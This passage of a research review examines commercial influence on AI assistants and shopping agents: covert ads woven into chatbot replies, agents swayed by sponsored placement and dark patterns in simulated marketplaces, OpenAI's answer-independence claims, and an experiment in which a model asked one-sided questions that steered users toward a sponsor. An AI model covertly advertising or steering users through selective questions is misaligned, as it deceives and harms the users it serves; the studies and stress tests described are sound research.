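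With a warning and labels, 55.5 percent of people still chose a sponsored book, a fall of 5.7 points that was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 15 points. The groups compared also came from two experiments run a few weeks apart, so people were not randomly assigned to see labels. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which may have weakened the labels' effect.

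The detection accuracy of 35.1 percent in the labelled group probably understates how many people saw the labels. Someone could read "Sponsored" on a card and still think the recommendations were fair. That person would answer no to the question about bias and score zero.

Results from other experiments differ on how much disclosure helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less easily persuaded after reading that a chatbot intended to persuade them, and 79.1 percent of them remembered the notice afterwards. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on a chatbot that flattered its users, including one warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Neither experiment was about shopping.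 In the first experiment's control group, 29.5 percent reported seeing a label that said they were talking to an AI, although the researchers had not shown them one, which is a reason for caution about any survey of what people noticed.

Ads are even harder to recognise when a model works them into its sentences. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024; journal version 2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that did this. Software chose a product to suit the topic and what it had inferred about the user, and a prompt told the model to mention the product in its reply. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a disclosure in the bottom right corner of the screen. Even with the disclosure, 49.15 percent noticed no ads. Many participants noticed the products but didn't necessarily think of them as advertising. Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads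 as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, but those who had the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy.

Tang and Shin (2026) argue in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. As of May 2026, however, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented system that auctioned places in an assistant's generated text.

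*GEM-Bench* (2025) and *AdSteer* (2026) use a language model instead of human participants to judge whether users would notice a link in a reply. Ai and colleagues give good reason to doubt such judgements. They had eight leading models compare the same pairs of ads that people had compared. When the order of the ads in a pair was swapped, even the most consistent model gave contradictory answers about a quarter of the time.

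### Whether people valued what they chose

Salvi and colleagues also let participants swap their book for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the models really persuaded participants, because people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have taken the money.

The result may also reflect how little most participants cared which book they got, which probably made them easy to persuade. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar. Someone about to spend $150 on headphones may resist more.

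The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels all along. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people's trust in a conversation may be unusually fragile. The evidence for this is weak where the model did no persuading. In the carousel group, 14 people gave up their book for the dollar and one gave up the dollar for the book, compared with 10 and five people in the search group.

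### How a correct ranking can still lead to a worse choice

In the cases so far, somebody wanted to promote the prominent product. Guo and colleagues use a mathematical model of a market to show that an assistant could also mislead people while ranking every product correctly. They did not test this result on shoppers.

The model has three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. Each comes from a different firm, which charges all shoppers the same price. A shopping platform carries two of the products and earns a commission on them. Without AI, shoppers compare only those two. The assistant can find all three and has exact information on how much each shopper would pay for quality. It ranks the products by their value to that shopper minus the price, without regard to commission, and shows the top two.

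Shoppers then choose between the two themselves. As in salience theory, they give too little weight to price or quality, whichever stands out less. The firms anticipate all of this when they set their prices.

The table below shows an example of one shopper on a platform that carries A and C. The figures are invented, but in the model, competition between the firms sets the prices. Price stands out in both pairs, so the shopper counts only 70 percent of each product's value.

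| Pair shown | Product | Worth to the shopper | Price | True gain | Gain as the shopper sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | A | $150 | $100 | $50 | 0.7 × 150 − 100 = $5 |
| Without the assistant | C | $60 | $38 | $22 | 0.7 × 60 − 38 = $4 |
| With the assistant | A | $150 | $95 | $55 | 0.7 × 150 − 95 = $10 |
| With the assistant | B | $120 | $72 | $48 | 0.7 × 120 − 72 = $12 |

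Without the assistant, the shopper buys A and gains $50. The assistant then correctly ranks A first and B second, and A is now cheaper than before. But next to B, the extra $23 for A seems too much for a modest improvement, so the shopper buys B instead and gains only $48. B costs $28 less than A did originally, but its quality is worth $30 less to the shopper.

In the model, only some shoppers lose in this way. When the platform carries A and C, shoppers as a whole are better off with the assistant, because prices fall and some people move up from C to B. The platform earns less because it receives no commission on B. The harmful switch doesn't serve the operator's interest, so it isn't commercial steering here.

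An operator could use the same mechanism to raise revenue through its choice of the second product. If A/B tests showed that one alternative led shoppers to choose products with higher commissions, the operator might keep showing it while still ranking the best product first. An audit that checked only the top recommendation would find nothing wrong. This is an argument from incentives, and Guo and colleagues don't report any company doing it.

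A platform can also gain without changing the ranking. When it carries A and B, adding the assistant can raise the prices of both and increase the platform's profit. This happens when the firm that sells B stops competing for the shoppers who care least about quality. To win them from C, it would have to cut its price for everyone, so it keeps a higher price and sells only to shoppers comparing B with A. Under some conditions, this leaves shoppers as a whole worse off than without the assistant.

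The example's weakest assumption is that shoppers ignore the assistant's opinion and compare the two products as if nobody had ranked them. A real assistant might well call A the best choice, and the evidence on rankings and defaults suggests that some people would follow that advice. A single recommendation could then protect the shopper in the example from the switch to B, provided the recommendation was right.

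## How software agents that shop respond to position and badges

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches, compares and buys on a user's behalf. It could prevent the mistake in the last example by making the comparison itself. Guo and colleagues also model this case, but they assume the agent always picks the product whose value to the user most exceeds its price. Real agents might come close to this, since software can check every item on a long list. But experiments in mock shops show that agents also respond to position and badges, in some cases more strongly than people do.

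### Shuffled products in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a web shop that displayed eight real Amazon products, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. They gave screenshots of it to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each model to buy something that would suit a typical person. In nearly 4,000 trials per model, they shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave randomly chosen products a tag such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

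The researchers fitted the choices to a standard formula:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

P(j) is the chance that the agent picks product j. U is a score that adds up the effects of a product's position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The sum covers all eight products. This is El Housni and Ibn Brahim's formula with exp(U) in place of v and without the option of buying nothing.

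Adding β to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(β). The odds are the chance that the agent picks the product divided by the chance that it doesn't. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. A product with a 10 percent chance in the bottom row has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Moving it to the top row raises its odds to 0.378, a 27 percent chance. The table gives the same calculation for other changes to a product that starts at 10 percent.

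| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right, so no single slot was best for every agent. The "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced a product's chances, but the top row helped more than the tag hurt, if only just for Gemini. An advertiser who paid for a place at the top would therefore usually still gain.

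Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The preferences also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so they don't come only from how models read images. But a model update could change them. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the released version clearly favoured the top. The office lamp and toilet paper that the model chose most often also changed, although the shop sold the same products.

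The request in these trials set no requirements, so no choice was strictly wrong, and favouring the top row does a user little harm when the products are about equally good. But the agents made clear mistakes too. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

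### Marketplaces that promote the wrong products

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, tested newer agents on requests with a right answer. They built nine simulated marketplaces modelled on real sites for goods and services such as lodging, groceries and freelance work. Each request combined firm requirements, such as a price limit, with preferences, such as the lightest laptop. Exactly one product met all the requirements and was best on every preference, and the agent had to find and buy it.

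Each task had a matched control, in which the site did nothing to favour any product, and a version in which the site used eight common commercial techniques to promote six of about 70 products. Software picked the six at random but always left out the best product. Both versions had the same products and prices, and the agent could find every relevant fact before paying.

Across five models and 52 tasks, agents bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time in the control and 17.3 percent when the site promoted other products. Most of the failures under promotion were purchases of the six promoted products, which rose from 1.3 to 62.8 percent of all attempts. Grok 4.3 bought a promoted product 91.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was the least affected, even at its low setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. Its rate of correct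 purchases fell from 91.0 to 53.8 percent.

Li and colleagues tested the techniques one at a time on GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, using the 20 tasks in their general store.

| Technique | What the site did | Bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| None | Matched control | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | Put promoted products in labelled slots near the top | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Listed promoted products first by default | 75.0% |
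| Drip pricing | Showed a basic price in the search results and the price of the requested version only on the product page | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundles | Preselected extras or upgrades | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | Added discount badges and comparison prices | 93.3% |
| Friction | Required extra steps to reach other products or undo a default | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | Added badges and displayed reviews more prominently | 96.7% |
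| Scarcity and popularity | Added notices of low stock or high demand | 98.3% |
| All eight | | 51.7% |

The techniques that determine what the agent sees first reduced good purchases the most, followed by the one that delays showing part of the price. Li and colleagues conclude that every technique reduces good purchases on its own, but there is little evidence for the weaker ones. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so scarcity and popularity notices changed the result of one attempt and trust signals changed two.

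These tests may overstate the effect on everyday shopping. Li and colleagues call the version with all eight techniques a stress test, and it measures only cases in which the shop's interests conflict with the user's. Real shops often promote products that sell well, and some of these will suit the user. If promotion worked against the user in half of all searches and made no difference in the rest, the average fall would be about 31 points instead of 61. Real requests also rarely have one right answer, and the second-best laptop may be nearly as good as the best.

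In *CAVEAT*, however, the wrong purchases were mostly poor ones. On a scale where the best product scores 1, they averaged about 0.11 when the techniques were on. The scoring is harsh, since a product that achieves half of the possible improvement on each preference gets only 0.25, but the average wrong purchase scored less than half of that.

Sponsored placement alone lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 36.7 points, compared with 48.3 for all eight techniques together, so the large effect does not depend on an unrealistic combination of techniques. The researchers also left out fake reviews, false urgency and other deceptive practices that an agent might encounter on a real site.

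### What the agents did wrong

Li and colleagues read the records of 200 attempts and found three recurring faults, which they then tested with separate experiments.

Agents often stopped searching too early. In one experiment, researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it every time and bought it in 48 attempts. This differs from the Expedia result, in which a hotel's position had no detectable effect on bookings once a customer had clicked. Li and colleagues infer that prominence changes how agents treat a product after seeing it. But the agents may have judged the product the same way as before and stopped searching before they compared it with a better one.

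Early stopping did the most harm in a larger version of the store, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. The best product was never on the first page in the default order, but agents could sort and filter. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90 percent of control attempts. With the eight techniques on, it never did in 50 attempts, each time buying an acceptable product without going past the first page.

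Another fault was substituting priorities that the user never stated. Li and colleagues call this "objective drift", but that phrase can also describe a company's whole product gradually coming to serve revenue, so "substituted priorities" is clearer. They tested for it by swapping the order of two preferences in a request, such as low weight and long battery life. Among the products it had inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the one that was best on the first-listed preference in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

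This is weaker evidence of a fault than the sponsored slot experiment. People often mention what matters most first, so the agent's guess was reasonable. It also never found the product that was best on both counts, so it may have had to prioritize one preference. And the user, not the shop, chooses the order of words in a request. It remains to be tested whether a shop could create a priority in the same way, for example by printing battery life in bold.

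Agents also committed to a purchase before they knew the full price. Li and colleagues found 23 cases in which an agent had already seen the best product but rejected it after misreading or forgetting a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the amount due. When drip pricing was the only technique used, GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable model than Sol, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 attempts, each time buying the drip-priced product. StubHub's customers also spent more when fees appeared late, but agents could avoid this more easily because checking one more page takes them little effort.

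### More reasoning and a stricter procedure

More reasoning helped a great deal in the smaller store. With all eight techniques on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7 percent of the time at low effort and 90.0 percent at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7 percent at low effort to 50.0 percent at medium, then levelled off. GPT-5 at low effort never bought the best product, and neither did the older GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode. Results from 2025 models are therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable the best current agents are. But the failures in the larger store came from GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, so reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem.

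Li and colleagues then designed a decision procedure to counter all three faults. Before browsing, the agent writes down the user's requirements, preferences and any priorities the user stated, and this record stays fixed. Before buying, the agent can call a checking tool, which requires it to show that it has covered the available products and that no missing fact could change the decision. The agent can rule out a product only if the product fails a requirement, or if another is at least as good on every preference and better on one.

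In the larger store, this procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of correct purchases from zero to 80.0 percent, or 12 of 15 attempts. The rate was 66.7 percent with the checking tool alone and 6.7 percent with the written record alone, which suggests that early stopping was the main problem there. In the smaller store, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 11.7 to 66.7 percent.

Simply telling the agent to follow the same principles was much less effective, raising Sol's result to 13.3 percent and Terra's to 30.0 percent. Terra took almost as many extra steps this way as with the full procedure, so the procedure's gain didn't come just from spending longer on the task. The full procedure took 2.6 times as long as normal browsing. It also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, reached only 4.2 percent with it, and 22.9 percent after further training.

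The procedure works best when software can check whether a product meets the user's criteria. For "find me good headphones under $150", an agent could record the price limit but would have to guess what "good" means. The agent also can't check products that a site prevents it from reaching.

### What a seller's sentence is worth

Shops control placement and badges, but sellers can also influence agents through their product descriptions. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, measures this influence in money. A model had to recommend one of two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but one product's description had an extra sentence. The researchers raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time, and they call the increase the sentence's price-equivalent. The main results cover seven models and 113,472 trials, with each product appearing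 first equally often.

At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", and nearly always chose headphones with a neutral factual sentence added. Counting only these choices would make the two sentences look about equally effective, but the best-seller claim had the same effect as a price difference of 12.9 percent, or about $17 on a $130 pair, compared with only 2.0 percent for the neutral sentence.

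Some sentences worked much better than others. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent with GPT-4o but 1.6 percent with Claude Sonnet. With GPT-4o, it was worth only 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, so the model responded to whether the experts were relevant. "Only a few left in stock" was worth at most 2 percent with any of the six models that engaged properly with the task. The figures depend on the wording of the request, and the audit used only six pairs of products in each of two categories.

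The same method puts a price on appearing first. That position was worth at most 3.2 percent for the models most sensitive to price, 14.0 percent for GPT-4o mini, and over 80 percent for two models that largely ignored price. Allouah and colleagues calculate a much higher value for the top row. In their shop, a product that moved up a row could cost 113 percent more and Claude Sonnet 4 would be just as likely to choose it. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 91 percent.

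This gap is partly due to the different models, but probably also to the products. When two pairs of headphones are otherwise identical, price is the only good reason to choose one over the other, so a small price difference can decide the choice. The eight products in the mock shop differed in many ways, so an agent had other reasons to accept a higher price. Neither figure reliably predicts how much first place would be worth in a real shop.

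### Whether agents are more biased than people

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found a weaker position bias in most models than in people. They gave 13 models 48 song titles in random order and asked each to choose four to preview. Most models chose about equally often from every part of the list, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured the top. People in an experiment published in 2006 favoured songs near the top of a random list much more strongly.

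The comparison is rough because the people heard real recordings of different songs and could sample as many as they liked. The researchers were also studying how agents copy one another, so position was a side issue. They suggest that people favoured the top because reading 48 titles takes effort. A model receives the whole list at once. This difference could also help explain the contrast with *CAVEAT*, in which agents had to take further steps to see more products and often didn't.

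Popularity swayed the same models more easily. In another condition, the list stayed in random order but showed how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The models' recommendations then moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's had, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. An agent that isn't swayed by list order can therefore still respond to a "best seller" badge. In *CAVEAT*, however, popularity notices had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because the request gave it better reasons to choose.

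Product order can affect AI models' choices much more than people's. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed the same 50 pairs of products to 30 people and 17 models. People chose the product they saw first 4 percentage points more often, which was not a significant difference. Among the models, the effect ranged from 35 points against the first product (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 89 points in its favour (GPT-4.1 Nano).

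Cherep and colleagues overstate their result for order when they write that the agents' biases exceeded people's on every dimension they measured. Only four of the 17 models showed a significant order effect on these pairs, and four had a smaller effect than people did. When the two products had equal ratings, 13 models showed a significant effect, usually in favour of the product they saw second, but the researchers didn't test people on those pairs. The human effect may have been small because two products take little effort to compare.

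The results for promotional messages are clearer. Messages such as a claim that a product was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter made people choose it 9.9 points more often on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 37.2 points more often. The effect of expert endorsements nearly disappeared when the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. A user can therefore protect against some badges by adding a sentence to the prompt, which was not true of position in Allouah and colleagues' shop.

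### When the agent's provider also earns from the shop

In these experiments, only the shop had a reason to steer the choice. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes how an independent agent could collect options from several platforms and rank them for its user, while each platform pursued its own sales. A shop that runs its own agent has less reason to have it look elsewhere. Amazon already runs both a shop and an agent, Alexa for Shopping, which can fill a basket and make routine purchases.

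A provider that earns ad fees or commissions from the shop also has less reason to correct the faults that Li and colleagues found. Their procedure more than doubles the time a purchase takes, and each promoted product that the agent rejects may cost the shop income. If the provider ran an A/B test on revenue, the agent that stopped early might earn more, and choosing it for that reason would steer shoppers without an explicit instruction to do so.

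This is an argument from incentives, and none of these experiments tested a shop's own agent. A provider also has reasons to improve its agent, because bad purchases lead to returns and may drive users away. Those reasons are weaker when users never learn that the agent missed a better product.

In Guo and colleagues' model, a provider can benefit even from an agent that always acts in the user's interest. The platform earns commission only on the two products it carries, so it does best by carrying A and B, which bring in the most revenue, and leaving shoppers to buy C elsewhere. It also earns at least as much from an agent that chooses for shoppers as from an assistant that leaves the choice to them.

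Prices can also rise. Shoppers who compare A and B themselves give too little weight to the difference in quality, which limits what the sellers can charge. An agent gives that difference its full weight, so both products can become more expensive if C is a poor substitute. A price rise after a shop introduces an agent therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent is biased.

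## Recommendation, advertising and question-asking systems joined to the assistant

Companies often earn money from assistants through separate systems that work alongside the language model. An ad selector, a product ranker or a checkout counts as a coupled module if it shares data, screen space or goals with the assistant. OpenAI denies that such links let ads affect ChatGPT's answers, and it has published enough of its reasoning for others to check it.

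### The argument for answer independence

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the principle of answer independence in January, about three weeks before the first ads appeared. On its help page for users, OpenAI now gives reasons for it, which fit together as an argument:

1. Ads run on separate systems from the chat model.
2. Advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses.
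3. ChatGPT can't see the ads that appear on a user's screen unless the user shares one with it.
4. Therefore, ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

The third premise does most of the work, because a model can't respond directly to something it never receives. For a given version of ChatGPT, it implies that

P(y | do(a), q, h) = P(y | do(b), q, h)

Here y is an answer, q is the request, h is the conversation so far along with any memories ChatGPT uses, and a and b are two ads. Replacing one ad with the other leaves the chance of every answer unchanged. The formula needs "do", as Qiu and Mei's did, because the ad system reads the conversation, so ads and answers will tend to match even if the ads have no influence.

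The conclusion can be false even if this equation holds exactly. The equation keeps h fixed, although earlier ads may have changed what the user has told ChatGPT. It also keeps the version of ChatGPT fixed, although OpenAI may have chosen that version partly for its ad revenue.

The first premise is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from OpenAI. According to EconoTimes, the ad services have their own models and code, so a delay in the ad system doesn't hold up an answer. A different model writes the neutral introduction to each ad. EconoTimes published this a day after OpenAI posted about the same subject on its *Engineering* page, so it is probably a summary of the company's description. Separate code makes it less likely that an advertiser's bid will accidentally affect an answer, but the two systems can still use the same data or be optimized for the same targets.

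OpenAI has also stated its claim more narrowly. In May, Awan of OpenAI told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" (Axios, *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*, 2026). The model is only one of the components that produce an answer, so this version would still be true if ad revenue affected retrieval or the choice of product cards.

Nothing in the studies described so far contradicts the second premise. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now place bids through outside software, but they are bidding for ad space, not for a place in the answer. However, the premise is only about what companies can do as advertisers. As merchants, the same companies can send OpenAI product data that affects which products ChatGPT shows.

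### Links between the ad system and the answers

The table lists the connections that could let ads or ad revenue affect answers despite the three premises.

| Link | Status | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and past chats | Documented: the ad system can use both | Users can turn ad personalisation off |
| Ads that users share with ChatGPT | Documented: the conversation can inform later chats | Advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT says about the ad |
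| Ad clicks as data about preferences | Documented for choosing later ads, denied for memory, unknown for training and product ranking | Clicks are not added to memory |
| Product feeds | Documented as a shared source; unknown whether ad results affect product ranking | Product results are not ads |
| Screen space | Documented | Ads are labelled and separate from the answer |
| Success metrics | Unknown whether ad revenue helps decide between versions of the assistant | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent |

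When personalisation is on, the ad system can use the current chat, including ChatGPT's own replies, along with past chats, memory and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Information can therefore pass from answers to ads, which OpenAI's promise allows.

A small flow of information from ads to the assistant is also documented. A user who sees an ad for headphones can select "Ask ChatGPT", which shares the ad so that ChatGPT can answer questions about it. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, it might mention the same headphones a month later because of that conversation, which would not have happened without the ad. Although the user chose to share the ad, it would still have changed the later answer.

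OpenAI says that viewing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to a user's ChatGPT memory, but it does not say on its help page whether it uses clicks to help train its models or rank products. An engineer might have good reasons to reuse them, since a click on an ad for sports headphones is useful evidence of what someone wants. But people can only click on ads they see, and advertisers pay to have their ads shown. A product ranker that learned from those clicks would therefore favour advertised products, just as one trained on raw search clicks favours whatever was already at the top.

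Product feeds connect advertising and search more closely. Retailers can create ad campaigns in bulk from their product catalogues, according to Modern Retail's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* (2026), and OpenAI's file format for merchants covers both ads and search. The shared format doesn't mean that ad spending affects search results, though spending could affect them indirectly.

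Suppose an ad campaign in ChatGPT sells an extra 1,000 pairs of headphones. The merchant then raises the sales-based popularity score in its feed, so the headphones may move up in ChatGPT's unpaid results, even for subscribers who never see ads. Each step relies on a documented feature or on published advice to merchants, but nobody has shown that the steps work together in practice or how much the score affects the ranking. Television advertising could have the same effect, but with ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI would both be paid for the ads and run the ranking they influenced.

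An ad on the same screen as an answer can affect the user's choice without changing the answer. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. If salience theory is right, an ad for $300 headphones below an answer could make a recommended $140 pair look less expensive. This would not break OpenAI's promise of answer independence, which covers what ChatGPT writes but not what the user decides after seeing the ad.

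The most important unknown in the table is whether the ad business and the assistant share success metrics. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its ad test. In August, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong, which gave it confidence to expand. It published no figures in either case. These statements suggest that OpenAI checks for harm to the assistant when it changes the ads. It's unclear from them whether OpenAI also considers ad revenue when it changes the assistant. If it does, revenue could steer answers by influencing which version of the assistant OpenAI chooses.

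### Independence from the operator's own revenue

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the promise most bluntly in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". Taken literally, this rules out selling influence to advertisers but not adjusting answers to increase OpenAI's own income. For example, OpenAI might prefer a version of ChatGPT that prolongs conversations and so shows more ads. No advertiser would have paid to influence an answer, and all three premises would still be true.

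OpenAI's other commitments go further. In January, it wrote that it optimises answers for what is "most helpful to you" and puts user trust and experience above revenue. If it follows the first commitment strictly, its own revenue can't influence answers either. But OpenAI decides how to measure helpfulness, and it can put users first while still using revenue to choose between two versions that users seem to like equally.

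Ad revenue could also change the quality of answers without favouring any seller. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model of an operator that offers several plans and chooses the quality of each. Ads interfere with the service, so people will pay less for quality on a plan that carries them. Better answers also make the ads more valuable, but when the operator offers plans both with and without ads, the extra ad income doesn't make up for this loss. The operator therefore offers lower quality on its middle plans than it would with subscriptions alone. This makes the cheaper alternative less attractive to subscribers on the best plan, so the operator can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

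In the same model, advertising can bring a useful service to more people, which is OpenAI's main argument for it. But OpenAI also says ads pay for higher quality on its free and low-cost plans, while the model predicts lower quality in the middle of the range. The model doesn't show that this has happened to ChatGPT Go, the low-cost plan with ads.

Ads also have a more modest, documented link to quality. People on the free plan who turn ads off may lose tools such as deep research, which reads many sources before it writes a report. OpenAI says that going ad-free doesn't change how ChatGPT answers. That may be true of any single reply, but someone who can no longer use deep research to compare headphones could easily end up with a different pair. The cause would be the limits OpenAI attached to the ad-free option rather than the content of any ad.

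### How a one-sided question changes a recommendation

When an assistant asks "what matters most to you?", it uses the answer to choose what to recommend. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether the choice of question could favour a sponsor even when the system making the recommendation doesn't know who the sponsor is.

Li divided the assistant into two parts. One language model saw two products and asked the user a single question. A simulated user answered honestly, according to preferences that Li had fixed in advance. A separate recommender then received the products, the question and the answer, but nothing about sponsorship. The questioner worked under one of three instructions:

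- The neutral version told it to ask about a useful difference between the products.
- The mild commercial version told it that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product, but that it should remain helpful.
- The targeted version told it to ask about the sponsored product's greatest strength and leave out its rival's.

In the main test of 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after neutral questions, 40 percent after mildly commercial ones and 70 percent after targeted ones. The targeted questions made 12 outcomes worse for the user and none better. They did no harm in the 16 cases where the sponsored product was the best choice. In the other 24, they made the recommender choose it half the time.

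One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones. Each has scores out of ten for three attributes, two of which are comfort and battery life. The example gives the first attribute no name, so call it sound quality. Pair A costs 103 and scores 9 for sound, 4 for comfort and 6 for battery life. Pair B costs 114 and scores 4, 10 and 6. A pair's value to a user is

U = Σ weight × score/10 − (price − lowest price)/400

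where the weights describe how much the user cares about each attribute. The questioner asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

| | Weight on sound | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery life | Answer | Value of A | Value of B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | Comfort | 0.760 | 0.525 | B |
| User 2 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | Comfort | 0.530 | 0.801 | B |

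User 1 cares mainly about sound and User 2 mainly about comfort. But both care more about comfort than about battery life, so they truthfully give the same answer and get the same headphones, B. B is right for User 2, but User 1 loses 0.235 compared with A. A question about sound and comfort would have told them apart.

The recommender correctly uses the information it has. If every combination of weights is equally likely at the start, the expected values of A and B are almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.64. Learning that the user prefers comfort to battery life raises the average weight on comfort from a third to a half and lowers the average weight on battery life to a sixth. The expected values become 0.60 for A and 0.71 for B. Battery life can't help A because both pairs score the same on it, and the user never had a chance to mention sound.

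This is a counterexample to a simple reading of answer independence. The recommender is separate from the commercial system and has no access to the sponsor's identity, but the sponsor still gains because the conversation influences the recommendation. In the earlier formula, the question has changed h. A language-model judge rated the final recommendation consistent with the visible evidence in all 20 targeted conversations it examined, including five in which the user lost more than 0.05. In all 20, it also flagged that the question had not covered the main difference between the products.

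The data were all synthetic, and the harmful questions came from an explicit instruction, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what shopping assistants do. Li also used the same template for every case, with two products that differed on two attributes. In practice, users can volunteer that they care about sound, and assistants can ask more than one question.

Under the mild instruction, the model's questions covered both important attributes in 39 of 40 cases, and no recommendation changed. This is some evidence that a model won't ask one-sided questions merely because it knows the platform would benefit. But the test was small and included only one model. Even if the 40 cases were independent, finding no changed recommendations would be compatible with changes in about 7 percent of conversations.

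One-sided questions could also arise without an instruction. Suppose an operator tries many follow-up questions and keeps those that lead to the most purchases. If B sells better than A, the operator may keep questions that bring out B's strengths, even though nobody intended to hide A's. Li did not test this kind of selection.

### Selling and ordering questions

An operator could also sell the right to suggest a question. Perplexity offered "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions" and has reportedly phased them out. Qiu and Mei call them one of the few deployed examples of commercial influence over what users do next.

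A seller may pay for a question that doesn't mention its brand. Suppose a manufacturer whose headphones have a long battery life earns $30 on each pair. If tapping a suggested question about battery life raises a user's chance of buying them from 20 to 26 percent, each tap is worth 0.06 × $30 = $1.80 to the manufacturer. It could bid that much for the place in a second-price auction. The operator would earn more by showing the question that sellers valued most, which might not be the one that would help the user most. The manufacturer would benefit even if the assistant answered the question with complete honesty.

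There seems to be at least one formal auction design for this kind of influence, since Li cites a 2025 paper by Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang called *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*. Qiu and Mei wrote in May 2026 that they knew of none. They are more convincing about the practical difficulty, which is attribution. To know that the question was worth six percentage points, the manufacturer would have to compare users who saw it with similar users who did not.

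The Sponsored Agents that OpenAI began testing in September are more transparent. A business's agent can ask whatever questions suit the business, but users reach it by clicking on an ad, so they have reason to expect a sales conversation.

Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, argues that an assistant's questions can influence a decision even when they all seem reasonable. Someone looking for a restaurant may have to say whether they prefer meat or fish, then whether they want somewhere elegant or informal. By the end, the assistant has done much of the choosing. This is valuable if the assistant is designed to find the best restaurant, but an operator funded by ads may gain if it recommends a different one or prolongs the conversation.

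Banchio and colleagues from Stanford and Reddit also find a limit to this power. The user makes the final decision, and the assistant has incomplete information about the user's tastes. An assistant that always follows the same strategy will therefore fail with some people, like a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Randomly varying the order of its questions and suggestions guarantees the assistant some success, whatever the user's tastes.

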